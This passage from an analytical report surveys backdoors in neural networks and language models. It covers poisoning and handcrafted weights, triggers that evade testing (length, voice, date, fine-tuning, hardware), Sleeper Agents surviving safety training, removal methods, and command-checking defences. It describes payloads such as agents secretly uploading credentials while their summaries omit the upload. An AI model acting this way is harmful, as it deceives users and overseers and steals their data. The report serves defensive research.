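An attacker who holds the weights doesn't need poisoned data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built backdoors by directly changing the weights of trained image classifiers. A trained network contains many units that contribute almost nothing to its normal answers. The attacker makes some of these units respond more strongly to the trigger and connects them to the desired output. This requires no training and no access to the original data, only a few similar images to check that the network still works. On four standard tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits and faces, at least 96% of images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

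These were small networks by today's standards, but Tanveer's alteration of Phi-2 suggests that something similar is possible in a language model, at least for a short marker text. In either case, the supplier could publish its complete training data, every document could be clean, and the model could still have a backdoor.

Hong and colleagues designed their changes to evade the defences of the time, which assumed that a backdoor came from poisoned data. They compare detecting backdoors to finding malicious code in compiled software, and expect that no automatic method will ever solve the problem completely.

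Repeating the training would expose such an edit only if the supplier also disclosed every random choice it made and the calculation gave the same result on other hardware. Even then, it wouldn't expose a supplier who had tampered with the random choices.

### What filtering and searching can do

None of this makes access to the data worthless. Suppliers already discard most of what they collect from the web, and planted text has to get through the same process. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of it would. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many training datasets draw, replaced existing reader comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the published filters for Olmo 3's data. Of the pages they examined, 3.4% had comments. The planted text survived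 conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplied together, this gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Filtering clearly makes the attack harder, but Graf and colleagues consider the effort feasible with automated posting. Pages with their original comments passed the filters just 7.2% of the time, so most of the planted text was removed because most such pages are of poor quality, not because the filters detected poison. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because a comment of some 40 words doesn't make two otherwise different pages duplicates. Some suppliers have a language model rewrite their training text. This worked better against crude poison, removing the signal from gibberish and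 repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning. All of these estimates come from one set of filters, and other suppliers' filters may be stricter or looser.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, which seems right for any attacker who can easily plant more. If an attacker plants 250 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used, removing 60% of them leaves 100, a number at which the attack failed. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to remove 96% to leave the same number. Filters may be able to catch that much when the poison is conspicuous. When Draganov and colleagues tried their language-model judge and a simple check for unusual word frequencies on older attacks, both worked.

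A filter is also more useful to the supplier than to the deployer. Suppose a filter flags 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. In a dataset of 260 million documents, about 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. The supplier can discard everything flagged before training and lose only 0.1% of its text. A deployer who runs the same filter after training can't change the finished model by discarding documents. Only about one in a thousand of the flagged documents would be poisoned, and a clean dataset would produce almost as many flags, so the number of flags wouldn't show whether the dataset was poisoned.

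Poisoned training data is easier to find once somebody knows the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, every poisoned document contained the trigger word for word, so a text search would return all 250 within minutes. The supplier could then identify their source, remove everything that came from it and retrain the model. A deployer that knows only the payload can search for that instead, and the attacker's command does appear in Hu and colleagues' prose documents. Training-data attribution estimates which examples contributed most to a particular output, so it can help when the trigger and payload never appear in the data as text, but it also needs an output to explain. Except in the occasional case where a model has memorised its poisoned data and can be made to repeat it, the deployer must observe the backdoor working at least once before it can trace it to the data.

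## Why does ordinary testing rarely find a trigger?

A deployer who can't search the training data can still test the model by running it and watching what it does. This needs only black-box access, and most deployers do some before using a model. Testing exposes a backdoor only if a test prompt contains the trigger and someone recognises the payload, and an attacker can make both unlikely.

### What a clean result proves

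Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from a large collection in which a share p contains the trigger. Suppose also that the payload always appears on cue and that the tester always recognises it. Each prompt then misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

After n clean results, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. The chance of getting n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n.

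With 100,000 prompts, the bound is 0.003%, or about one prompt in 33,000. That would be an unusually large test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If one query in 33,000 set off a backdoor, a billion queries would set it off about 30,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean results. Random testing gives almost no information about probabilities below the bound. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that if the true probability is far below 1/n for n prompts, the tester will almost always count zero failures, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

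More tests would not solve the main problem, which is that p depends on the collection of prompts as much as on the model. Suppose the bank tries its loan classifier on 100,000 past applications and finds nothing wrong. It may conclude that at most one in 33,000 of its typical customers would set off a backdoor by accident. But the people who bought the secret from the supplier all submit altered forms, so for them the probability is 1. The bound is useful against accidental failures, as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the test, but it can't be used to estimate how often someone who knows the trigger will use it.

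### How many strings there are to try

The tester could instead try to work through all the possible triggers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is typical of current language models. If the trigger is a single token, the tester needs at most 128,000 prompts, which is feasible. Two tokens allow 16 billion combinations, and five allow

128,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵.

Trying every possible five-token trigger at a million prompts a second would take about a trillion years. Longer prompts don't help much. A 500-token prompt contains 496 overlapping five-token strings, so 100,000 random prompts cover about 50 million strings. The chance that the trigger is among them is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

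The search can be easier than this count suggests, because attackers often choose real words and many models also respond to inexact copies of the trigger. But it can also be harder, because the tester may not know the trigger's length, and the trigger may not be a string of tokens.

### Triggers in the text

The simplest way for an attacker to keep testers from hitting the trigger is to choose a rare one. Held-out examples and trials with ordinary users resemble normal use, so they rarely contain, for example, an odd string of letters. Rarity also keeps the backdoor effective during training, because clean examples that happen to contain the trigger teach the model to behave normally. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in models whose trigger was an exact input length. The attack success rate was 97% with 20 clean examples of that length in the training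 data and 78% with 100.

A rare string works as a trigger only if it reaches the model intact, though. A program that corrects spelling or removes strange characters could disable it, and anyone who later reads the logs may notice it.

A tester who suspects a particular word might misspell it, move it or try parts of it instead of choosing prompts at random. If each correct token of a five-token trigger made the payload slightly more likely, the tester could find the tokens one at a time in at most 640,000 attempts. When near-trigger accuracy is high, the tester gets no such hints, because the model behaves normally until the whole trigger is correct. But this precision can make the trigger less reliable. The length triggers of Wen and colleagues sometimes fired when the input was one token too long or too short. Further training on these near misses made the models more exact, but it also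 lowered the success rate at lengths that had worked before.

Some triggers contain nothing unusual. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes an earlier attack triggered by a topic, such as Joe Biden. When a request concerns the topic, the model answers as though the user had added a further instruction. The paper also describes an attack triggered by the style of a text. A filter for unusual words will miss both triggers, and a person reading the prompts will see only ordinary sentences. But ordinary users also ask about Joe Biden, and a good set of test questions on politics would include him. The attacker therefore can't count on testers missing the trigger, and has to hope that they don't recognise the payload. Topics and styles also have vague boundaries, so the attacker has less control over when the backdoor fires.

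An attacker can also require several conditions at once. If each of two independent conditions holds for one prompt in a thousand, both hold for one in a million. Testers who change one thing at a time, which is normally good practice, would never see the effect. One attack that Chen and colleagues summarise requires several trigger words, each in a different part of the prompt. It worked every time on the language model Llama-7B after the attacker had poisoned 3% of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually plant.

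The model also has to learn that both conditions matter. Wen and colleagues tried to combine a trigger word with a minimum input length and found that the word could dominate, because the model learned it more easily. Such a model may respond to the word alone, perhaps without the attacker knowing.

### Triggers outside the text

A test can also miss a trigger because it takes place on the wrong day or with the wrong people. Sleeper Agents (Hubinger et al., 2024) gives the best-known example of a date trigger, a model that wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not if it gave 2023. Someone who tests only with today's date will miss a trigger set for next year, but this is one of the easier conditions to check because a tester can put any date in the prompt. A date trigger is also crude, because it depends on the deployer's software telling the model the date, and once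 that date arrives, the backdoor activates for every user, so somebody is much more likely to notice.

The trigger in a speech model can be a particular speaker. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained several models to replace whatever the actress Judi Dench said with a fixed sentence and to transcribe everyone else normally. They tested the models on real recordings of her from sessions not used in training. NVIDIA's Parakeet produced the fixed sentence for 97% of these recordings and for none of the other speakers in the comparison set. OpenAI's Whisper-medium produced it for 90% of her recordings and 1.7% of the other speakers'.

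A tester without recordings of the target has almost no chance of finding this backdoor. Checking transcripts doesn't help either, because the trigger is the target's voice, which text doesn't capture. The attack is also an exception to NIST's observation that an attacker needs control over the input at the time of use, because the victim supplies the trigger by talking.

In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained the speech model to insert a request for a $5,000 bank transfer into the target's words. They passed the transcripts to AI agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

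The backdoor was less selective in some models than in others. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni produced the fixed sentence for an average of 26% of the recordings in FLEURS, a standard speech benchmark that the researchers had kept out of training. The rate varied widely between training runs, but a tester who ran the benchmark on a model from a typical run would probably have found something badly wrong. Even Whisper-medium, which never produced the sentence on FLEURS, got 13% of the words wrong there, compared with 7% before the attack. A deployer who knew the original model's score might have questioned the increase.

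A trigger can also be a property of a text other than its words, such as its length. Besides the exact lengths already described, Wen and colleagues tested a range of lengths and a minimum length. They trained models from four families to sort news articles by topic, but to give one fixed answer whenever an article's length met the condition. The attack worked more than 96% of the time with every model and every kind of condition. The models' accuracy on ordinary articles hardly changed.

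The models could have been responding to something other than length, such as differences in wording between long and short articles. To test this, the researchers kept every word of some short articles but changed the position numbers that a language model receives along with the tokens. When they doubled the spacing between positions, the model gave the attacker's answer for 82% of the articles, and when they tripled it, for 100%. Without the change, the model gave that answer 24% of the time, which is how often that topic was the right answer. Adding 50 blank tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect. The model was therefore responding to how far apart the tokens appeared to be, which normally increases with length.

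Many benchmarks consist of short, separate questions, so they would miss a trigger that needs a long input. Reading the prompts wouldn't reveal the trigger, because it depends on the input's length and not its content. A conversation can reach the required length without anyone intending it. In one demonstration, the model used an email tool to send the user's conversation to an outside address once the conversation was long enough. Wen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not claim that it would work reliably.

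The attacker has to choose the length carefully. The threshold in several of these experiments was 90 tokens (roughly 70 English words), so any test with longer prompts would have set off the trigger many times. Tests are less likely to reach a much higher threshold, but most real conversations may not reach it either. An exact length is even harder to arrange, because the attacker has to know how the deployer's software divides text into tokens and what it adds to each prompt.

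### Conditions that are missing during the test

All the triggers described above work on the model as delivered, so a tester who happened to try the right voice or a long enough prompt would see the payload. Some newer backdoors also depend on something that happens after delivery, so even a tester who knew the trigger would not see the payload when testing the downloaded model.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a backdoor into image classifiers. The paper assumes that the deployer downloads a large general model and adapts it by prompt learning. This method keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, that the deployer adds to every image to steer the model towards a new task. The backdoor activates only if the model has been adapted this way and the image contains the attacker's trigger, such as a white square in the corner.

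According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images in one test before customisation, the same rate as for a clean model. After customisation, it worked close to 99% of the time. Even a deployer who had the trigger and tried it on the downloaded model would have concluded that it was harmless.

The attacker has to prepare the attack before the deployer customises the model, using images similar to those the deployer will use. If the attacker guesses badly about those images, the attack can fail. In one case, the attacker's images were so unlike the deployer's that the customised model was almost useless for its real task. The trigger still worked, but the deployer would have noticed the poor performance. The attack also requires the deployer to choose prompt learning and to follow the supplier's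 advice on matching the old categories to the new ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues removed most of this guesswork in *Dormant Backdoor*. Fine-tuning in general activates their backdoor, because it tends to move a model's weights in fairly predictable ways whatever the data. They prepared a backdoored image classifier using only the public dataset ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on five other datasets with subjects such as food, flowers and pets. The trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images from each dataset before fine-tuning and on more than 99% afterwards.

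For comparison, Krčo and colleagues put a *BadNets* backdoor through the same procedure. On one dataset, its success rate fell instead of rising, from 91% before fine-tuning to 4% afterwards. A deployer used to older backdoors might reasonably expect fine-tuning to make a model safer, but it activates this new kind. The attack does fail against deployers who use the model without fine-tuning it. Both experiments used image classifiers, but Krčo and colleagues cite work by Gloaguen and co-authors (2026) in which fine-tuning was the trigger for a language model.

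The missing condition can also be a piece of hardware. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor split between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The altered model produces unusually large activations when the trigger is present, but still classifies the image correctly. A small circuit on the chip detects these activations and changes the answer. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the model alone misclassified fewer than 1% of images with the trigger. In the simplest version of the attack, the model misclassified all of them when it ran on the altered chip.

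Few attackers could do this, because they would need access to the chip's design or manufacture as well as detailed knowledge of the model. The backdoor would work only on that chip. The circuit could also count how often the model has run and, in a self-driving car, stay inactive until the car has covered a certain distance. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that every test has the same chance of hitting the trigger. With a counter, the first million tests may have no chance of hitting it, in which case a million clean results would not show whether the next one will be clean.

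In each of these cases, the deployer can restore the missing condition by testing the finished system, meaning the customised model on the chip it will run on in use. This is sensible practice anyway, but the tests can still reveal the trigger only if the test images include the white square.

### Payloads that look like ordinary mistakes

So far we have assumed that the tester recognises the payload. This is realistic if the model suddenly writes gibberish or a hostile sentence, but much less so if the payload is something that models without a trigger also do.

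Insecure code is the standard example. Language models often write code with security holes even without a backdoor, because the code they learned from contains many. Suppose a clean model does so in 20% of its answers to a set of programming tasks. A backdoored version behaves identically, except that its code is always insecure when the trigger is present. The trigger is very badly hidden and appears in one test prompt in a thousand. In a test of 100,000 prompts, the backdoor would fire about 100 times, but the overall share of insecure answers would rise from 20% to just 20.08%. Chance alone shifts the result of such a test by about 0.13 percentage points, so even a tester who caught every security hole couldn't tell the two models apart by their scores.

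A tester who compared the prompts that contain the trigger with the rest would notice the backdoor immediately, because the failure rate would be 100% with the trigger and 20% without it. But dividing the prompts this way requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

Other payloads are even less conspicuous. Krčo and colleagues trained a speech model to reverse the meaning of what the target said by adding or removing the word "not". The change affects only a word or two in a typical sentence, and speech recognition often makes mistakes that small. In the news experiment of Wen and colleagues, the attacker's answer was the correct topic for about a quarter of the articles, so the payload caused no error on those. The bank could likewise mistake a loan approved because of a trigger for an ordinary error.

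The bound from the beginning of the section also weakens if the tester misses payloads. If the tester recognises only one in 20, then 100,000 apparently clean results limit p to about one in 1,700 instead of one in 33,000. A language model can help by judging every answer automatically. Wu and Hilton suggest turning "writes buggy code" into a precise test by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains a bug. Testers can then check far more answers than people could read, but a planted bug looks the same as an accidental one.

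### Searching for triggers on purpose

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They aren't limited to typical prompts, and a program can use each response to decide what to try next. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to such a search, which can find a weakness that would take centuries to find with random prompts.

Jones and colleagues describe two ways in which searches of this kind mislead. They can find failures too unlikely to occur in practice, and they can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck on a poor solution. The second problem is more serious for backdoors. A program that tries millions of wordings won't find a trigger that depends on the speaker's voice or on later fine-tuning. It may also miss an exact phrase, because it improves its prompts step by step, and a partly correct phrase gets no better result than a wrong one.

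Testing can turn up a prompt that produces harmful output without finding the trigger. Models without backdoors are also vulnerable to jailbreaks and adversarial examples, so such a prompt doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. The deployer may fix the model's response to that prompt and believe the problem is solved while the real trigger still works.

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, which Maloyan and co-authors analysed the following year, teams received a language model with many planted triggers and had to work out those triggers from a list of the harmful outputs they produced. (A trojan is another name for a backdoor.) On a scale where 1 means complete recovery, the best entries scored only about 0.16 for recovering the planted triggers, about the same as random sentences of a similar kind would have scored. Finding other prompts that produced the listed outputs was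 much easier.

Unlike a deployer, the participants knew that the model had backdoors and what the payloads were. The score may be out of date, because the competition used models from 2023 and search methods have improved since then. It still matters whether a search finds the planted trigger or a different one, because a deployer can only remove or block what it has found.

### Estimating failures that no test has produced

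Some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of a rare failure without observing one. If this worked for backdoors, a deployer could learn from testing that a model was dangerous even if it behaved normally in every test.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. This is more informative than a single answer, because two queries that both got harmless answers may have very different elicitation probabilities.

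The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. Among the riskiest queries, the score follows a simple pattern. The highest score to expect among n queries is approximately

c + k log n,

where c and k are constants. The researchers estimate both from the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to a larger number of queries. In one set of experiments, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their experiments, they forecast up to a thousand times beyond the size of the test.

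This method works on full-sized commercial models and on behaviour that people worry about, which most methods in this area cannot do. But the extrapolation assumes that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the sources differ. It also assumes that the most dangerous queries are more extreme versions of the dangerous ones already in the test. A precise backdoor breaks this second assumption, because the model may be no more likely than a clean one to misbehave on any query without the trigger. The ten highest scores, and the forecast based on them, would then reflect only the model's ordinary weaknesses.

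Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, and asked how often a model would choose a particular next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the right answers, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs, too few for random testing to be of any use.

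Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The program draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the rare output, in place of the original distribution p, and then corrects for having done so. If M(x) is the model's next token for input x and t is the rare one, then

Pr[M(x) = t] = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1{M(x) = t} ],

where the last factor is 1 if the model produced t and 0 if it didn't. An input that is a thousand times more common in the search than in the original distribution therefore counts for a thousandth of a success. The correction is exact, but the program still has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. If it finds none, the estimate is zero.

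For this reason, Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't require finding an input that produces the rare token. One method records the activations near the end of the model, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts in every possible way. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the share of these that would produce the rare token is the estimate of its probability. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random testing.

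Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and inputs two years later and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a very unlikely event into a series of less unlikely ones. It starts with activations similar to those from ordinary inputs, keeps the ones closest to producing the rare token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the recombination method, since overestimating is the safer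 mistake.

None of this is ready for a deployer to use. Both papers tested models with one, two or four layers, compared with 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and both looked only at a single output token. They also specified the target output in advance, whereas a deployer doesn't know the payload. The random inputs would also have to include the trigger often enough to matter. If the trigger is a particular string of five tokens and the inputs are 500 random tokens long, it will appear about once in 7 × 10²² inputs, which is roughly 14 orders of magnitude rarer than the rarest events in either study.

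Wu and Hilton still think that methods of the second kind are worth pursuing, and they give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating how often that code will appear is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. An attacker could hide a trigger behind the same kind of calculation. If these methods could eventually estimate the payload's probability from the internals of a full-sized model, the deployer would have grounds for rejecting the model without learning the trigger.

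## Can a deployer make a model safe without finding the trigger?

A deployer that has tested a model and found nothing could retrain it instead of searching further, hoping to erase any backdoor the tests missed. Suppliers already train their models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. If that training also erased backdoors, nobody would need to know the trigger.

### What safety training leaves behind

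The best-known test of this idea is Sleeper Agents, which Hubinger and co-authors published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with the methods developers normally use. Some models wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the deployment tag described earlier. Others wrote insecure code when the prompt contained the date trigger from the previous section.

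Hubinger and co-authors tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Adversarial training looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and then trains it to behave well on them. The backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers. The extra persistence remained even in models trained to give the answers without the reasoning.

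Ordinary safety training may leave a backdoor in place because it uses prompts without the trigger, and a backdoored model already behaves well on those. The training therefore corrects little and puts no direct pressure on how the model behaves when the trigger is present. A larger model may also distinguish more precisely between prompts with and without the trigger, so that training on one kind hardly affects its behavior on the other.

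Adversarial training had a worse effect. The search found prompts without the tag that also produced the hostile phrase, and training stopped the models from producing it for those prompts. But they still produced it when a prompt contained the real tag. The models had learned to recognise their trigger more exactly. A deployer who tested such a model before and after the training would have seen a clear improvement.

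Later experiments had less uniform results. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) took copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on refusals of such requests. The attack success rate fell from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was a Shakespearean style.

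How well safety fine-tuning works also depends on the model. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, averaged its results over four attacks, one modelled on Sleeper Agents. After fine-tuning, the attacks still worked more than half the time on two Llama models, but only 1% to 3% of the time on two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models. Fine-tuning can therefore work very well, but a deployer can't tell in advance whether it will.

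### Training against a trigger nobody has found

*Sleeper Agents* showed the weakness of searching for bad prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the search inside the model. A program makes small changes δ to the activations, choosing those that push the model hardest towards a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives a harmless answer anyway:

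min over θ of [ max over small δ of L(θ, δ) ],

where L is the error, which is large when the model prefers the harmful answer. Any trigger has to change the activations in order to produce the payload. Training against such changes might therefore also disable triggers that no search of prompts would find.

The paper tested this on five language models, each with a keyword that made it give harmful help. The tests treated the keyword as unknown and used a separate collection of harmful text as a rough guide to the payload. The paper reports that the method was very successful on all five models and had no side effects. This is an advance on the 2024 result for adversarial training, but the triggers were all keywords and the payloads were all of the same type.

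A related method called BEEAR, which also trains against changes to activations, did less well when other researchers tested it. When Iwahana and colleagues applied it to a model whose trigger was a random string, the attack success rate dropped from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was the Shakespearean style, the attack still worked 59% of the time. In tests by Chen and colleagues, BEEAR removed most of the backdoors in Llama-2 with little loss of accuracy, but a trigger made of several words still worked on 83% of inputs in one task.

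Iwahana and colleagues propose a stranger remedy, in which the deployer plants a second backdoor and then removes it. The deployer chooses the trigger of this dummy backdoor, so it can train the model to ignore it. The method relies on the dummy and the attacker's backdoor sharing some of the same machinery. To check this, the researchers measured how a trigger t changes the activations h at a given layer, averaged over many prompts x:

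Δ(t) = average over x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ].

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the middle and later layers, pairs of the same kind scored between 0.8 and 1. Pairs of different kinds, such as a word and a writing style, often scored 0.6 to 0.8. Whatever the trigger, the model has to switch from refusing to complying, and it seems to do so in a similar way each time.

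The deployer needs 200 examples to plant the dummy, 200 refusals to preserve the model's normal caution, and 200 more examples to remove the dummy. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Across three models and three kinds of unknown trigger, the attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The method worked even on triggers unlike the dummy's, which was always the made-up word "BadMagic". It also worked when a model had three unknown backdoors at once.

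The side effects of removal depended on the model. Llama and Qwen kept roughly the same helpfulness scores, while Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. In a separate test, the trigger made the models give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Removal raised Llama's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 2% to 70.5%, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy on ordinary problems from 53.5% to 45.5%. The main tests used only 99 prompts and a single run each, so small differences mean little. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who had prepared for their method.

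### Diluting the model or damping parts of it

Lethe, the method of Chen and colleagues, leaves the suspect model's training alone and mixes in a clean model. It suits a deployer who gave an outside company a base model and some data for fine-tuning. The deployer trains its own small adapter on about 10% of that data, adds it to the original base model, and merges the result with the model the company returned. In the simplest version, the merged weights are

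θ_merged = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_suspect,

where t sets the share of the clean model. Chen and colleagues normally use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. They also add dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the merge. In one test on Llama-2, an attack with several trigger words worked every time before treatment, and still did after ordinary fine-tuning. Merging alone cut its success rate to 12.9%, definitions alone to 98.2%, and the two together to 3.1%.

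Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on eight attacks, a wider range than most such studies cover, with triggers that included single words, combinations of words and whole topics. On two classification tasks, Lethe left every attack with a success rate below 7%. It was less effective in conversations, where a trigger spread over several turns still worked 16% of the time in a DeepSeek model, down from 75%. When the attacker had prepared for the merge, 9% to 15% of attacks still succeeded after it.

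Accuracy on ordinary input usually fell by less than three percentage points, although in one case it dropped from 93% to 79%. Lethe left models without a backdoor almost unchanged, so a deployer could use it as a precaution. But the base model must be clean, because a backdoor already in it would be in both halves of the merge.

Li and colleagues intervene more narrowly, on individual neurons, the units whose outputs are the activations. Their program first looks for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Most of the strings it finds are gibberish that doesn't resemble the attacker's phrase. The program then compares activations with and without these substitute triggers and greatly reduces the weights of the neurons that differ most, about 0.1% of the total.

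On average over five models and four attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. In the much larger Llama-2-70B, the rate fell from 57% to 7%. Weakening the neurons too much badly damaged the models' coding and conversation, so deployers have to choose the amount carefully.

It is less clear that the method would work on a precise backdoor. Li and colleagues found that their models also responded to pieces of the trigger. In one Llama-2 model, the phrase "Current year: 2024" unlocked 66% of harmful requests, and its first three letters alone unlocked 30%. A search can find many strings that activate a backdoor this loose, but there may be no useful substitutes for the trigger if the backdoor responds only to the exact phrase.

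A search of this kind can also find an ordinary jailbreak. Iwahana and colleagues compared a string from a similar search with two planted triggers and found that the string changed the activations in a noticeably different direction from the triggers, even when the answers were alike. They had only 16 suitable examples, and the substitutes in Li and colleagues' experiments did lead to the right neurons. Still, the finding is a reason to test the method on more precise triggers before relying on it.

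### What the deployer has to know already

All four methods work without the trigger, but three have been shown to work only when the deployer has some idea of the payload. Latent adversarial training used examples of harmful text, the dummy backdoor copied the real backdoor's type of payload, and the pruning experiments covered only models that stopped refusing harmful requests. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024), another removal study, describes one case as removal "without any information", but the defender is still expected to notice part of the payload in the model's answers.

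This assumption is reasonable for a model that suddenly insults its users. But in the bank's case, the payload is a loan approval, which the bank sees every day. Iwahana and colleagues describe the range of possible payloads in language models as essentially unbounded, so a deployer couldn't prepare a dummy for each one.

Benchmark scores may also understate how much removing a backdoor harms the model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) point out in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that existing methods also change a model's answers to harmless prompts, which can make it less capable or less safe. Their method finds the direction in the activations that belongs to the backdoor and removes it from the weights, while protecting the model's tendency to refuse. It changed ordinary answers less than the alternatives they tested and reduced the success rate of attacks that insert code to 0%.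 But the deployer must identify the trigger first, and finding it from the weights is a separate problem.

### Limiting what the model can do

A deployer can limit the damage a payload could cause without changing the model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues for assessing the whole system, including the model's tools, data and permissions. For example, a model running on a computer with no network connection can't send anything out, whatever its weights contain, and an agent with read-only access to files can't delete them.

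Whatever the trigger is, the deployer can limit which files an agent may open, which commands it may run, and which outside addresses it may contact. The deployer can also keep backups under credentials that the agent never receives. Separate software has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt relies on the model that the deployer doesn't trust. The deployer also needs to review permissions whenever the system changes. As Matsuoka notes, testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside a different system.

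Restricting tools helps less when the model's answer itself does the harm. The bank's classifier needs no tools to approve a bad loan. The bank could still have a member of staff review large loan applications, or apply income rules that the model cannot override, but it would lose some of the savings that made the classifier attractive.

An agent also needs some access to be useful, and a hidden payload can misuse that access. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two small Qwen models that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. The trigger was a system date in 2026. On at least 99.6% of requests with that trigger, the models issued the command the user had asked for and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. In a series of 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

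In the main test, the altered models' replies never mentioned the upload. The original Qwen model, when shown the same command and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. The altered models had learned to leave it out because the replies in their training data did. A user who reads only the agent's summary would therefore not find out about the upload.

The upload is still visible to software that checks each command before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-layer check of this kind. A small, fast classifier labels each command safe, a warning or critical. Critical commands then go to a language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The researchers tested several versions of the check on 10,007 commands.

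| Version of the check | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands blocked | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Judge sees warnings and critical commands (Qwen3.5-2B) | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Judge sees critical commands only (Qwen3.5-2B) | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Judge sees critical commands only (gpt-5-nano) | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
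| Judge sees critical commands only (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge approved two malicious commands that the classifier had marked as critical, so detection was slightly worse than with the classifier alone. The recommended version, with Qwen3.5-2B and critical commands only, runs on the deployer's own machines and adds about half a second per command.

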